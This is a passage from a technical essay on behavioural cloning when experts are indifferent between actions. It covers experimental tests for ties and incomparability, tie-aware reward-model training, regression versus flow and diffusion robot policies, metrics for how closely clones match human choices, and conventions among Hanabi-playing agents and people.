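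That calculation assumes that an indifferent driver's choices are independent, and habits violate that assumption. Suppose indifferent drivers' habits follow the Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.5$ from the third view. About 45% of them would then take the same side six times in a row, and the probability of indifference would fall only to 31%. Even 100 passes on the same side would leave it at about 10%. If every indifferent driver had an unbreakable habit, repetition would provide no evidence.

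Variation doesn't prove a tie either. Bouacida describes a method by Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva that sets a threshold and treats every option chosen more often than that as one of the person's best, and the rest as errors. With a threshold of 20%, the method would count both sides as equally good for the driver who split seven to three. But it would also find ties for many of the students who switched answers on purpose to spread their risk.

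### Adding a small bonus

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a different test in 1954, and the economist Eric Danan later formalised it. If two options are exactly tied, any small gain attached to one of them should tip the choice. The experimenter offers a bonus $\varepsilon$ for going right, and on another occasion the same bonus for going left. Let $v_L$ and $v_R$ be the values of the two sides. A driver who follows the bonus both times shows that

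$$|v_L - v_R| \le \varepsilon$$

So a successful test puts a limit on how strong the preference can be but can't show that it is zero. A smaller bonus gives a tighter limit, until the bonus becomes too small for people to notice or care about.

If a bonus fails to make Ann go right, the result is harder to interpret. If breaking the habit costs her effort worth $h$, she goes right only when the bonus $\varepsilon$ exceeds $v_L - v_R + h$. Bonuses of different sizes can reveal this sum, but not $v_L - v_R$ and $h$ separately. The sum is enough to predict whether Ann will take a shorter route on the right, but determining whether passing on the right would satisfy her requires $v_L - v_R$ by itself.

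### Letting people name several options

Bouacida's own method, called *pay-for-certainty*, combines a bonus with a direct question. People name as many options as they like from a menu, and they get one of these, drawn at random by a computer. Someone who names $k$ of the $n$ options also earns a bonus of $k\varepsilon/n$.

An islander might value vegetarian and four-cheese at €5 each and ham at €4, with a bonus of 30 cents. Naming only vegetarian is worth €5.10, and naming both favourites is worth €5.20. Naming all three earns the whole bonus but brings a one-in-three risk of ham, which lowers the expected total to €4.97. The islander therefore does best by naming exactly the two tied favourites. If ham were worth €4.90, however, naming all three would be best, at €5.27, and an observer couldn't tell from the answers that the islander slightly preferred the other two to ham.

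Without a bonus, the opposite error can occur. An indifferent person loses nothing by naming only one favourite. Under fairly mild assumptions, Bouacida proves that the true acceptable set lies between the two answers:

$$c_0(S) \subseteq c(S) \subseteq c_\varepsilon(S)$$

$c_0(S)$ is what a person names from menu $S$ without a bonus, $c_\varepsilon(S)$ is what the same person names with one, and $c(S)$ is the acceptable set. When the two answers agree, that shared answer is exactly the acceptable set.

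Bouacida tested this by having people in a Paris laboratory choose among four paid tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, remembering letters and copying letters. Participants answered every possible menu once without a bonus and once with a total bonus of one cent. For 18% of participants, the two answers agreed on every menu, which identified all their acceptable sets. For another 40%, the answers gave upper and lower limits on these sets. Most of the others failed on only one or two menus, perhaps by mistake.

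People named more than one task in 54% of choices, and when there was no bonus, only 15% of people never did so. Bouacida picked these tasks because earlier work suggested that people have strong feelings about them, so ties may be at least as common elsewhere. The more people knew about the tasks, the fewer they named, but ties remained common even among those who had practised each task for a minute. Among people whose sets the method identified completely, 97% made choices that fitted a single consistent ranking with ties.

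People's explanations of their choices can be sincere but mistaken, as they were for the shoppers who chose stockings by position. These answers avoid that problem because, under pay-for-certainty, people only have to name the options they would be content to receive, and may then have to accept any one of them. Some people might still name several options because they enjoy the random draw.

### Indifferent, or unable to compare

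A driver who knows two routes well may find them equally good. Another driver may find the left one safer and the right one quicker, and not know how to weigh safety against speed. Danan points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that someone who can't compare two options still picks one when forced to, so their choice doesn't reveal a preference.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that choices from several menus can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. Suppose someone is choosing between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, and is then offered a third option, the same week by the sea with a free breakfast. A person who was indifferent between the first two now prefers the improved seaside week to both. A person who couldn't compare sea with mountains probably still can't, because a free breakfast doesn't make them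 easier to compare. If allowed to name several options, this person would name the improved seaside week and the mountains, and reject the plain seaside week.

| Menu | Indifferent person names | Person unable to compare names |
|---|---|---|
| Sea, mountains | both | both |
| Sea, sea with breakfast, mountains | sea with breakfast | sea with breakfast, mountains |

Under Eliaz and Ok's test, two options can be tied only if the person always accepts or rejects them together. The person who can't compare the two options fails this test on the second menu, because they accept the mountains and reject the plain seaside week.

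The test is less conclusive in the other direction. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) notes that the same choices always fit a person who is never indifferent and cannot compare any two options that they don't strictly rank. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that a reluctance to respond to small improvements reveals an inability to compare only if the person's choices meet certain conditions of rationality.

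Gerasimou instead lets people defer the decision. Someone who is indifferent gains nothing by waiting, whereas someone who can't compare the options may prefer to wait. In his model, people choose whenever some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defer. Two options are tied if people always accept or reject them together, and impossible to compare if people never choose either one while the other is available.

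Gerasimou tested this with 273 people and 50 menus of gift-card pairs, drawn from six pairs worth £20 each. Everyone could choose more than one pair from a menu, and about half the participants could also answer "I'm not choosing now". Putting off a choice cost 30 pence if the computer later selected that menu for payment, while changing one's mind cost £1.20. In the final data, which he released (Gerasimou, 2026), three models of stable preferences together fitted about 55% of people well. A complete ranking fitted 33% best, and an incomplete one 22%. In an earlier analysis, nearly 80% of the people whose choices the models fitted well had at least one tie. Among those with incomplete rankings, nearly two thirds had both ties and pairs they couldn't compare.

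*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) also found that some people's choices made more sense if they deferred when they couldn't compare the options. But people may defer for other reasons, such as to keep their options open or learn more. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) therefore used an experiment without deferral.

In one experiment, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger and could split their chances between the two bets. For each bet, they also said what probability of winning an ordinary lottery would be just as good, and they could answer with a range. Someone who thinks the shapes are equally likely to be larger should answer 50% for both bets. Even very flexible theories of complete preferences don't allow a person to answer "45% to 55%" for both and split their chances evenly.

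People split their chances in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of those rounds, and a wish to hedge could explain another 38%. The remaining 30% didn't fit any of the complete preferences that Halevy and colleagues considered, so at least that share was due to people being unable to compare the options.

Ordinary choice data can miss differences in how people compare their options. In the experiment, people picked the larger of two squares 58% of the time and the larger of two rectangles 55% of the time, which is no clear difference. Yet half of them answered exactly 50% for both squares, and only 18% did so for both rectangles. For the squares, 32% of people gave a range for at least one answer, compared with 54% for the rectangles. The rectangles were presumably harder to compare because each has two side lengths. A clone trained only on which shape people bet on would have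 almost the same data for both pairs.

The distinction affects what a clone should do next. If the driver is indifferent, the clone can pick either side and go on. It can also do this if the driver can't weigh safety against speed, but then getting more information or asking a question might lead to a better decision.

### Training data with room for a tie

Designers of machine learning systems can build some of these tests into the data they collect. The simplest step is to ask several people for one action each, but someone who is indifferent and someone with a firm preference would both give a single answer. Asking each person to mark every acceptable action avoids this problem. Corrections also provide evidence. If a clone passes on the right and Ann, sitting beside it, doesn't take the wheel, the right was probably good enough for her. If she does take over, she may still be acting only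 out of habit.

Ratings and comparisons are more common for language models and image generators. A comparison usually trains the system through the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the Boltzmann model for two options:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

This formula has no outcome for a tie. Standard training simply drops tied pairs, according to *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on judging generated video. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the resulting models often give tied pairs quite different rewards. A version with ties adds a number $k$ greater than 1, so that one option has to be clearly better before people are likely to name a winner. In its usual form,

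$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + k\,e^{r_B}}$$

and the probability that neither wins is the probability of a tie. *Reward Lightning* uses $k=5$. With equal rewards, each option wins with probability 1/6 and the other 2/3 goes to a tie. If $A$'s reward is 3 higher, it wins 80% of the time, and a tie has a probability of 19%. Training on tied pairs then brings their rewards close together.

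But a "no difference" answer needs a precise meaning. The evaluation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separates "tie" from "both bad / cannot judge", since two passes that both end in a crash may be equally bad without either being acceptable. *SoliReward* uses ties only between good videos. If two videos both show distorted bodies, one may be far more distorted than the other, and training the system to score them equally would make its judgements worse.

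An overall tie can also conceal a trade-off. In *EditReward* (2025), people may give two edited pictures the same overall mark because one follows the instructions better and the other looks better. The method turns such a pair into two training examples, each labelling a different picture as better, which made training smoother and the gains on validation data more consistent. But if the system gives each picture only one score, the opposite labels pull the two scores together just as a tie would. The system has to score the two qualities separately to preserve the trade-off.

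Adding ties doesn't always help. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens next in simple games, compared leaving tied pairs out with counting them as half a win for each side. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties reduced the prediction error of a simple baseline from 0.115 to 0.086, but RENEW's error rose from 0.078 to 0.085. In a sliding puzzle, RENEW's error fell from 1.32 to 1.27, and the baseline's error barely changed. Most of these differences could be due to chance.

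Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, give a reason why many ties are useless. Let $m$ be the difference between the rewards that the model currently gives the two options. Counting the pair as half a win for each gives a loss of

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The slope of this loss is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. It is zero when $m=0$, so a tie that the model already scores as equal doesn't change the model. At $m=1$ the slope is 46% of its maximum, and at $m=4$ it is 96%. The most informative ties tend to be those where the model scores one option much higher than the other.

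Moya and colleagues use ties to remove a model's reliance on irrelevant features, such as an answer's length. They take an answer that people preferred, change something that shouldn't matter, and label the two versions as tied. Collecting more ordinary comparisons doesn't remove the reliance, because the irrelevant feature still predicts which answer people prefer. In tests on simple models, neural networks and language models, choosing ties by their expected effect worked about as well as choosing them at random, and required fewer ties.

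The same approach could correct a clone that has learned to go left whenever there is a parked van. A designer would find scenes with a van where the clone strongly favours the left, and label left and right as equally good. But the designer would first have to learn, from the driver or from the road, that both sides are open and that the van is irrelevant.

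## Does doing the task well depend on reproducing the expert's variety?

Many roboticists would say that doing a task well depends on reproducing the expert's variety. They argue that people demonstrate a task in several ways, and that a policy trained with squared error averages them, while a generative policy keeps them separate and so succeeds more often. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, still gives the variety of human demonstrations as the reason for the move to generative policies.

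Averaging good actions can make a robot fail, but that may not be why generative policies have often beaten *regression*, which here means training a policy to output a single action per situation, usually with squared error. Generative policies also train on noisy inputs, compute each action in several steps, and tend to use newer networks. Any of these differences could explain their success.

### Regression with the same network

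To separate these possibilities, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (*Much Ado About Noising*, 2025) gave both kinds of policy the same network. They turned a flow-matching network into a regression policy by setting two of its inputs, the noisy action and the time, to zero and training it to output the expert's action directly. They compared the two policies on 28 benchmarks, using three kinds of network for the single tasks and the pretrained model π0 for LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tasks with written instructions.

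When each method used its best network, regression came within 5% of flow on all but a handful of tasks. The exceptions demanded high precision, such as Tool-Hang, in which a robot has to fit one part into another and hang a tool on it. The two methods did not differ substantially on Push-T, which is often used as an example of a task with two valid routes. Changing the network often affected performance more than switching between regression and flow.

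Pan and colleagues then looked for variety in the flow policies themselves. If a policy chooses between separate options, averaging its samples should make it fail, just as averaging makes the driver fail. So they replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples and measured how often the robot succeeded.

| Task | One random sample | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 |
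| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Averaging barely hurt, so these policies can't often have been choosing between actions with a bad one in the middle. Even on the symmetry axis of the T-shaped block, where both ways round are equivalent, all the sampled routes went to the same side. (Chi and colleagues saw their diffusion policy use both sides from a position like this, so the result probably depends on the network and its training.)

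A policy can behave in varied ways without random sampling. Over 1,000 runs in the simulated kitchen, regression completed the tasks in about as many different orders as flow did. Small differences in the situation were enough to change the order.

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test by removing ties from the data. They took a trained flow policy, fixed its starting noise at zero so that it always took the same action in the same situation, and recorded its runs as new demonstrations. A flow policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded 72% of the time, and a regression policy trained on them succeeded 64%. The flow policy's advantage here can't come from capturing several options, because the data has only one option per situation.

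Reproducing the expert's variety may still explain part of the advantage on human data. The scores there were 78% and 58%, a gap of 20 points, and the gap fell to 8 when the demonstrations came from a program without that variety. Pan and colleagues say that the gap "shrinks somewhat", which seems an understatement. But the program's demonstrations probably also lacked the pauses and slips that make human ones hard to fit, so the lack of variety need not account for the whole reduction.

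### A two-step policy that cannot sample

Pan and colleagues' own explanation starts by dividing a flow policy into three ingredients: it learns a distribution, it receives noise during training, and it computes an action in steps that each have their own training target. They then built policies without the first ingredient. The one that worked, the *minimal iterative policy*, has only two steps and minimises the average of

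$$\lVert \pi(s, 0, 0) - a \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi(s,\; 0.9a + 0.1u,\; 0.9) - a \rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the expert's action, $u$ is random noise and the last input tells the network which step it is on. When the robot is running, the policy makes a first guess, multiplies it by 0.9 and feeds it back in to get the final action. It adds no noise at this stage, so the same situation always leads to the same action.

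This two-step policy performed about as well as flow. On four groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate was 90.6% for regression, 92.5% for flow and 92.7% for the two-step policy. Adding noise in training without the second step did not improve on regression, and adding the second step without noise made performance worse.

Since the two-step policy can't draw different actions in the same situation, these tasks evidently don't require that ability. It doesn't follow that the policy averages as regression does. For the driver, the first guess is −0.4 as usual, so the second step receives −0.36. In training, the blends for left passes lay around −0.9 and those for right passes around +0.9, with a spread of only 0.1. A blend at −0.36 is far more likely to have come from a left pass, so the ideal second step outputs almost exactly −1. The car then passes on the left every time. With an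 exactly even split, the first guess is 0, the ideal second step also returns 0, and the car crashes. (A real network may behave differently, because it never saw inputs near −0.36 or 0 in training.)

Pan and colleagues instead attribute the success of both policies to *manifold adherence*, which means that a robot's actions still resemble the kinds of action experts took in nearby situations, even after it has drifted away from the demonstrations. To measure this, they disturbed recorded runs slightly and calculated how much of each predicted action lay outside the space spanned by the neighbouring expert actions. Flow and the two-step policy did better than regression on this measure, although all three had the same error on held-out demonstrations. Pan and colleagues don't know why computing in steps improves adherence, and they offer only preliminary evidence that better adherence causes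 the higher success rates.

### A rival explanation for the gap

Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, blame squared error itself. Its gradient grows in proportion to the error, so a few badly predicted actions can dominate training. In robot data, errors tend to be larger in some situations than in others, and very large ones are more common than a bell curve would predict.

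Their policy outputs one action $f(s)$ and an estimate $\sigma(s)$ of how large the error is likely to be. For an action chunk made up of $d$ numbers, the loss is

$$d \log \sigma(s) + \frac{\nu + d}{2} \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\lVert f(s) - a \rVert^2}{\nu\,\sigma(s)^2}\right)$$

The logarithm limits the influence of a large error, and $\nu$ controls how strongly. Zhou and colleagues recommend setting $\nu$ to $4d$. The policy needs only one pass through the network. On nine simulated tasks with one kind of network, squared error reached 81.7%, diffusion 93.8% and the new loss 95.3%. With a transformer, squared error reached 82.6%, diffusion 94.3% and the new loss 91.9%. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained model for a simulated humanoid robot, squared error reached 35.6%, flow 42.3% and the new loss 50.0%.

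Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can't represent several options, and they suggest it for tasks with few options. For the ten passes, the new loss is lowest at about −0.67, which clears the obstacle. For an even split, it is lowest at 0, as squared error is.

The two explanations give different causes, but in both cases a policy with one action per situation closes most or all of the gap. Precision may also have contributed to older results that people took as evidence for variety. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, cites an insertion task with a 1 mm tolerance on which Florence and colleagues' energy-based policy succeeded 83.3% of the time and regression 6.7%. The survey also notes that ACT, the widely used method for two-armed robots, sets its hidden code to a fixed value when the robot is running. ACT's success therefore isn't evidence that robots need to sample different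 strategies.

### The benchmarks contain few ties

A test can show that variety is unnecessary only if the task offered a choice. Datres and colleagues therefore estimated how many distinct kinds of action the demonstrations contain per situation. For each sampled situation, they found the most similar moment in each of the other demonstrations, kept those that were close enough, and clustered the action chunks that followed. On their four navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 known routes, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. The table shows the averages for robot data.

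| Demonstrations | Chunks of 10 actions | Chunks of 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Pushing two blocks | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Grasping tissue (real robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

All the rows except the last are simulated benchmarks, and their averages are close to 1. Regression did well on several of them, as it did for Pan and colleagues. On LIBERO it succeeded 93.6% of the time, against 92.3% for flow, but on Push-T it was behind, 0.72 to 0.83. In the block-pushing task, it got an average of 1.99 of the two blocks into place, against at most 1.61 for flow. Shafiullah and colleagues' squared-error clone had scored zero in a similar task, which suggests that the rest of the system matters a lot.

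Benchmarks with low averages can still contain ties. If one situation in 15 has two options and the others have one, the average is 1.07, the figure for Push-T. Each run could still include a real decision. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start or at a few branching points.

Pan and colleagues attribute the lack of variety in their policies to sparse data, in which two demonstrations rarely reach nearly the same situation and then continue differently. Their results are good evidence about why flow does better on these benchmarks, but they don't show how well regression would do if several actions were often equally good.

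### A robot with two safe places to grasp

Datres and colleagues set up a physical task in which two actions were equally good. A surgical robot had to grasp a piece of bowel tissue in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive area in the middle, which might represent a tumour. The robot could safely grasp the tissue on either side of that area. The researchers recorded 45 demonstrations for each side and tested each policy in 20 trials. In the table, MMD and Sinkhorn are two ways of comparing the pooled hidden codes with the distribution that the policy draws from.

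| Policy | Successful grasps | Grasps of the sensitive area | Sides used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | neither |
| Flow matching | 19 | 1 | both, equally |
| Hidden code with penalty | 17 | 2 | both |
| Flow matching on hidden codes | 16 | 0 | both |
| Hidden code, pooled penalty (MMD) | 13 | 3 | both, almost equally |
| Hidden code, pooled penalty (Sinkhorn) | 17 | 2 | one |

Regression averaged the two approaches and headed for the sensitive area every time. The Sinkhorn policy lost one of the two approaches during training but still succeeded in 85% of its trials. Flow matching, which used both approaches equally, succeeded in 95%. With 20 trials each, two policies that both succeed 90% of the time would differ by at least 10 percentage points in about 40% of comparisons. The MMD policy used both approaches almost equally but did worse than the Sinkhorn policy.

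To do a task like this, a policy has to avoid the invalid actions between the valid ones, but it doesn't have to produce every valid action. Yang's obstacle experiment fits this, because sampling policies lost their large advantage when the average of the two routes also reached the goal.

This is only one robot task, and an unusually clear one. The policy's only inputs were four numbers giving the position of the instrument's tip and whether the gripper was open, so nothing in the scene could push regression towards one side. The Sinkhorn policy settled on a single side by accident. A designer who wants that outcome would need a more reliable method, such as training only on demonstrations from one side.

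### Variety only at decision points

If ties occur at only a few moments, a policy could save its randomness for those. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, do this by changing where flow matching starts. Instead of pure noise, the starting point is a blend

$$a_0 = (1-w)\,h + w\,u$$

where $h$ is the robot's recent actions, $u$ is noise, and a small network chooses the weight $w$, between 0 and 1, for each dimension of the action. With $w$ near 0, the policy is almost deterministic. With $w$ near 1, it is ordinary flow matching. Training raises $w$ where demonstrations with similar recent actions go on to differ more than the policy's starting points do. Elsewhere, $w$ tends to fall, because recent actions are usually closer to the next action than noise is. The policy also takes fewer steps when $w$ is low.

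Jia and colleagues tested MARS on eight simulated tasks and four real ones. They deliberately balanced the demonstrations for the real tasks between two options. In one task, a robot picked up a mug by the rim in 100 demonstrations and by the handle in another 100. MARS balanced the options about as well as flow matching in simulation, and slightly better in three of the four real tasks. It took about 5 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 28 for flow matching, and Jia and colleagues report a 16.67% improvement in average success. A nearly deterministic policy that always starts from recent actions took 3 milliseconds but used only one option. In a simulated navigation task with four routes, that policy sometimes reached the goal by a single route and often got stuck near an obstacle.

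MARS shows that a policy can keep the expert's options without being random throughout. But MARS also gives flow matching a better starting point, so its results don't establish that using both options raised the success rate. $w$ also rises with any variation in what happens next, including when a demonstrator has an unsteady hand or is heading for a destination the robot can't see.

Having both options available can also cause problems. Machado and Antonelo trained a diffusion policy to drive through a simulated city without a planned route. The policy could produce both left and right turns, but it drove inconsistently. During training, they added a regression branch that predicts the expert's action directly, so that the image-processing part of the network would also learn from this prediction. The branch is absent when the car drives, so the policy can still choose between turns.

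### What action chunks contribute

Regression and generative policies now both usually predict action chunks. Chunks can help a policy stay with one option, and many people think this is why they work so well. Lazzati and colleagues tested that idea with a *delayed policy*, which never commits to a sequence of actions. It chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. They also tried a policy that picks a random delay at each step. The table shows success rates in percent.

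| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO, 10 long tasks | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool-Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

The benefit from action chunks was far larger than the usual gap between regression and flow. But random delays produced nearly all of the same benefit without any commitment to a plan, so on these tasks the benefit must come mostly from something other than that commitment.

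Part of the expert's variety comes from pauses. People opening a drawer tend to stop for a moment once they reach the handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. A policy whose only input is the current situation has no record of how long it has waited, so it waits or moves with some probability at each step. A policy whose input includes enough of the past can reproduce the pause. In a record of single actions, this mixture of waiting and moving could easily be mistaken for a choice between equally good actions.

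Acting on older observations also limits how errors build up, because the robot had drifted less when it made them. In a worst case that Lazzati and colleagues analyse, a small error can double at every step, growing about a million-fold over 20 steps. If the policy can predict the expert's actions ten steps ahead equally well, their bound for both chunks and delays is only $11^2 = 121$, up to a constant. Finally, a policy trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations. Using these predictions one after another has some of the benefit of combining several models, which a single fixed delay lacks.

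None of this stops regression from averaging. In the tissue task, regression predicted chunks of ten actions and carried out two before planning again, yet it failed every time. Longer chunks can even create more ties, because two routes that start alike may diverge before the chunk ends. The estimates for tissue grasping rose from 1.47 to 2.27 when the chunks grew from 10 to 30 actions. On Push-T, Datres and colleagues' regression policy scored 0.73 when it predicted ten actions and carried out five, but 0.33 when it predicted and carried out 30. The flow policy's score also fell, from 0.85 to 0.62, so much of the loss probably came from acting for too long without a new observation.

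### What data would settle the question

Ordinary demonstrations record one action per situation, so they can't show what else the expert might have done. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect the missing actions by returning to exactly the same situation and asking the demonstrator again. This is easy in a simulator, or with a planning program that can propose an action without moving anything.

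The first experiment used an artificial task with four equally likely kinds of valid action and 1,000 recorded actions. With one action for each of 1,000 situations, a diffusion policy memorised that action and almost never produced the other three kinds in the same situation, even in 100 attempts. With 100 actions for each of ten situations, it used all four kinds evenly. With 100,000 recorded actions, the difference disappeared because the policy could learn from similar situations. The lack of variety therefore came from sparse data, since the same kind of network could represent all four kinds.

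In one situation in a simulated truck-unloading task, ten samples from a policy trained by questioning the expert repeatedly included three of the four possible grasps, while ten samples from an ordinary clone all chose the same one. The extra variety helped when a program generated several candidates and chose the best, and when the policy learned from its own better attempts. The policy also succeeded more often in single runs, so repeated questioning may help even a robot that needs only one good action.

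To settle this question, researchers would need to ask experts the same question repeatedly and carry out each recorded action to the end, to confirm that the options are equally good. They would include ties where averaging the actions fails and ties where it works, and separately vary how precise the robot has to be. They would also report results at the decision points separately, so that the many moments without a choice don't hide them. None of the studies above does all of this.

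The same network could then be trained with regression and with flow matching, each once on all the demonstrations and once on only those that take a single option. If regression trained on one option succeeds as often as flow matching trained on all the demonstrations, the task doesn't require the expert's variety. If flow matching still succeeds more often when both are trained on one option, its advantage comes from something else, such as the noise used in training or computing the action in several steps. Blocking the usual option in some test runs would measure how much a policy's success rate drops when it has learned only that option.

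## Do clones choose as people do?

A robot that uses only one of two safe grasps can still do its job well, so a success rate can't show whether a clone chooses as people do. Researchers therefore often count how many of a person's next actions the clone predicts correctly, but that count is almost useless when several actions are equally good.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a driver goes left with probability $p$ and a clone predicts left with probability $q$. The clone's expected accuracy is

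$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

When $p$ is one half, this equals one half for every $q$. A clone that always predicts left and one that tosses a coin both score 50%, and no clone can do better without information about the next pick. When $p$ is 0.7, the clone that always predicts left scores 70%, while a clone that reproduces the driver's split scores 58%, even though it resembles the driver more.

Log loss doesn't have this fault, because its expected value is lowest when the clone's probabilities equal the driver's. It splits into two parts:

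$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is the *entropy* of the driver's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. The second part is the clone's error. For a driver who chooses by tossing a coin, a clone that gives left a probability of 50% has an expected loss of 0.693, and one that gives it 99% has an expected loss of 2.31. Researchers often report the exponential of the log loss, called *perplexity*. A perplexity of 2 means that the next choice was as hard to predict as a fair coin toss.

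$H(p)$ is usually unknown, which makes perplexity hard to interpret. A perplexity of 2 is the best possible score for a clone of someone who decides by tossing a coin, but a bad one for a clone of Ann, who always goes left. To find out how predictable someone is, a researcher needs repeated choices by the same person. Pearce and colleagues, for example, compared two samples of one player's Counter-Strike games.

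A clone is *calibrated* if people go left in 70% of the cases where it gives left a probability of 70%, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is worth checking, but a calibrated clone can still miss how individuals choose. Suppose half the drivers always go left, like Ann, and half always go right, like Ben. A clone that always gives left a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but checking each driver separately shows that it is wrong for all of them.

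### Measuring variety

Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, measured variety directly. Their D3IL benchmark contains five simulated robot tasks with human demonstrations, and for each task they listed the distinct ways of succeeding, such as which block the robot pushes first. They run a clone many times and calculate its *behaviour entropy*:

$$-\sum_{b \in B} \pi(b)\,\log_{|B|} \pi(b)$$

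Here $B$ is the list of behaviours, $|B|$ is how many there are, and $\pi(b)$ is the share of runs in which the clone shows behaviour $b$. The result is 0 if the clone always shows the same behaviour and 1 if it shows every behaviour equally often.

A clone with no randomness could still score well by going left from some starting positions and right from others. The benchmark therefore has a second measure, the *conditional behaviour entropy*, which is the average of the entropies for each starting position. In the benchmark's results, clones that output a single action per situation score 0 on it.

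In one task, a robot has to push a hollow box into place from the inside or the outside. A diffusion policy succeeded 85% of the time with an entropy of 0.75, which is what a 79:21 split between inside and outside pushes would give. A version of ACT, the method for two-armed robots, succeeded 89% of the time with an entropy of 0.03. When the robot had to push two blocks into two zones, ACT again had the higher success rate (95% against 92%) and far less variety (an entropy of 0.07 against 0.86).

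A clone can have an entropy of 1 and still not behave like a person. The researchers deliberately collected roughly equal numbers of demonstrations of each behaviour, including 500 for each way of pushing the box. If people choosing freely pushed from the outside nine times in ten, a clone that matched them would score 0.47 and look worse than one that split its choices evenly.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which option is chosen more often. Going left 70% of the time and going right 70% of the time both have an entropy of 0.88. Total variation distance does distinguish these two clones, which are 0.4 apart. But when the human record is short, even a perfect clone's distance from it is above zero on average. For ten passes by a driver who tosses a coin to choose a side, the average is 0.12. Hanna ran simulations to estimate the size of this effect in chess, where some pairs of players had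 only 25 recorded games against each other.

### Testing for persistence

None of these numbers shows whether a clone keeps to its choices. Let $q$ now be a driver's long-run share of lefts, and suppose that it varies between drivers with mean $m$ and variance $v$. If each driver's passes are otherwise independent, the chance that two passes by the same driver are on the same side is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q^2 + (1-q)^2\big] = 1 - 2m(1-m) + 2v$$

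Lasting differences between drivers raise $v$, so each driver's passes match one another more often than you would expect from the overall tally alone. A researcher can check whether the same is true of the clone's passes.

The clone has to run on its own for this test. In an ordinary prediction test, it receives the person's real history before each prediction, so it never has to stick to a choice it made itself.

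### Cloned card players

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A player can use a turn to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The team loses a life if someone plays the wrong card. Experienced players infer far more from a hint than its literal content. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much more, using a method Fukushima had proposed earlier that year with Hua-Dong Xiong and Ehsan Moradi Pari.

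For every card that someone plays, they calculate the probability that it will fail, using only the visible cards and what the hints literally guarantee. The *convention gap* compares this with what happens:

$$\Delta = \text{average predicted failure rate} - \text{actual failure rate}$$

A player who immediately plays a red card that a partner has pointed out knows its colour but not its number. This is reckless if the hint means only what it literally says. On that reading, 41.1% of such plays by the most advanced artificial agent in the study should have failed. Only 0.8% did, a gap of 40.3 percentage points, because a colour hint had come to mean "play this card" among these agents. A partner who simply tends to point out playable cards would also produce a positive gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove that there is a convention.

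The agents came from off-belief learning, a training method with a series of levels. At level 1, agents learn to take hints literally. At each later level, they learn to read hints as if an agent from the previous level had given them. The overall gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. It was 26.2 points in 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so these are not casual players.

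People differed most from the agents in using a hint about one card to get a partner to play another. In a *finesse*, that other card has received no hints. The human games contained 193 plays that fitted this pattern after a colour hint. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 rarely makes such plays.

Fukushima and Puphal then trained a clone on 1,700 human games from a second collection from the same website. As a control, they trained an identical network, with the same settings and amount of data, on games played by level 5. They registered their predictions before training either clone. If the control reproduced its source's habits and the human clone did not, the small amount of data could not fully explain the human clone's failure.

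When paired with a copy of itself, the human clone scored zero in every game and the control clone scored zero in 97.2% of games. Fukushima and Puphal therefore paired each clone with an unchanged level-5 agent for 500 games and counted only the clone's plays. The table gives the convention gap in percentage points.

| Card played | People | Level 5 | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, just after a colour hint about it | 51–52 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
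| Any card, just after a colour hint about another card | 61.3 | 13.7 | −5.7 |
| Any card, just after a number hint about another card | 41.1 | 10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | 48.8 | 23.5 | −32.0 |
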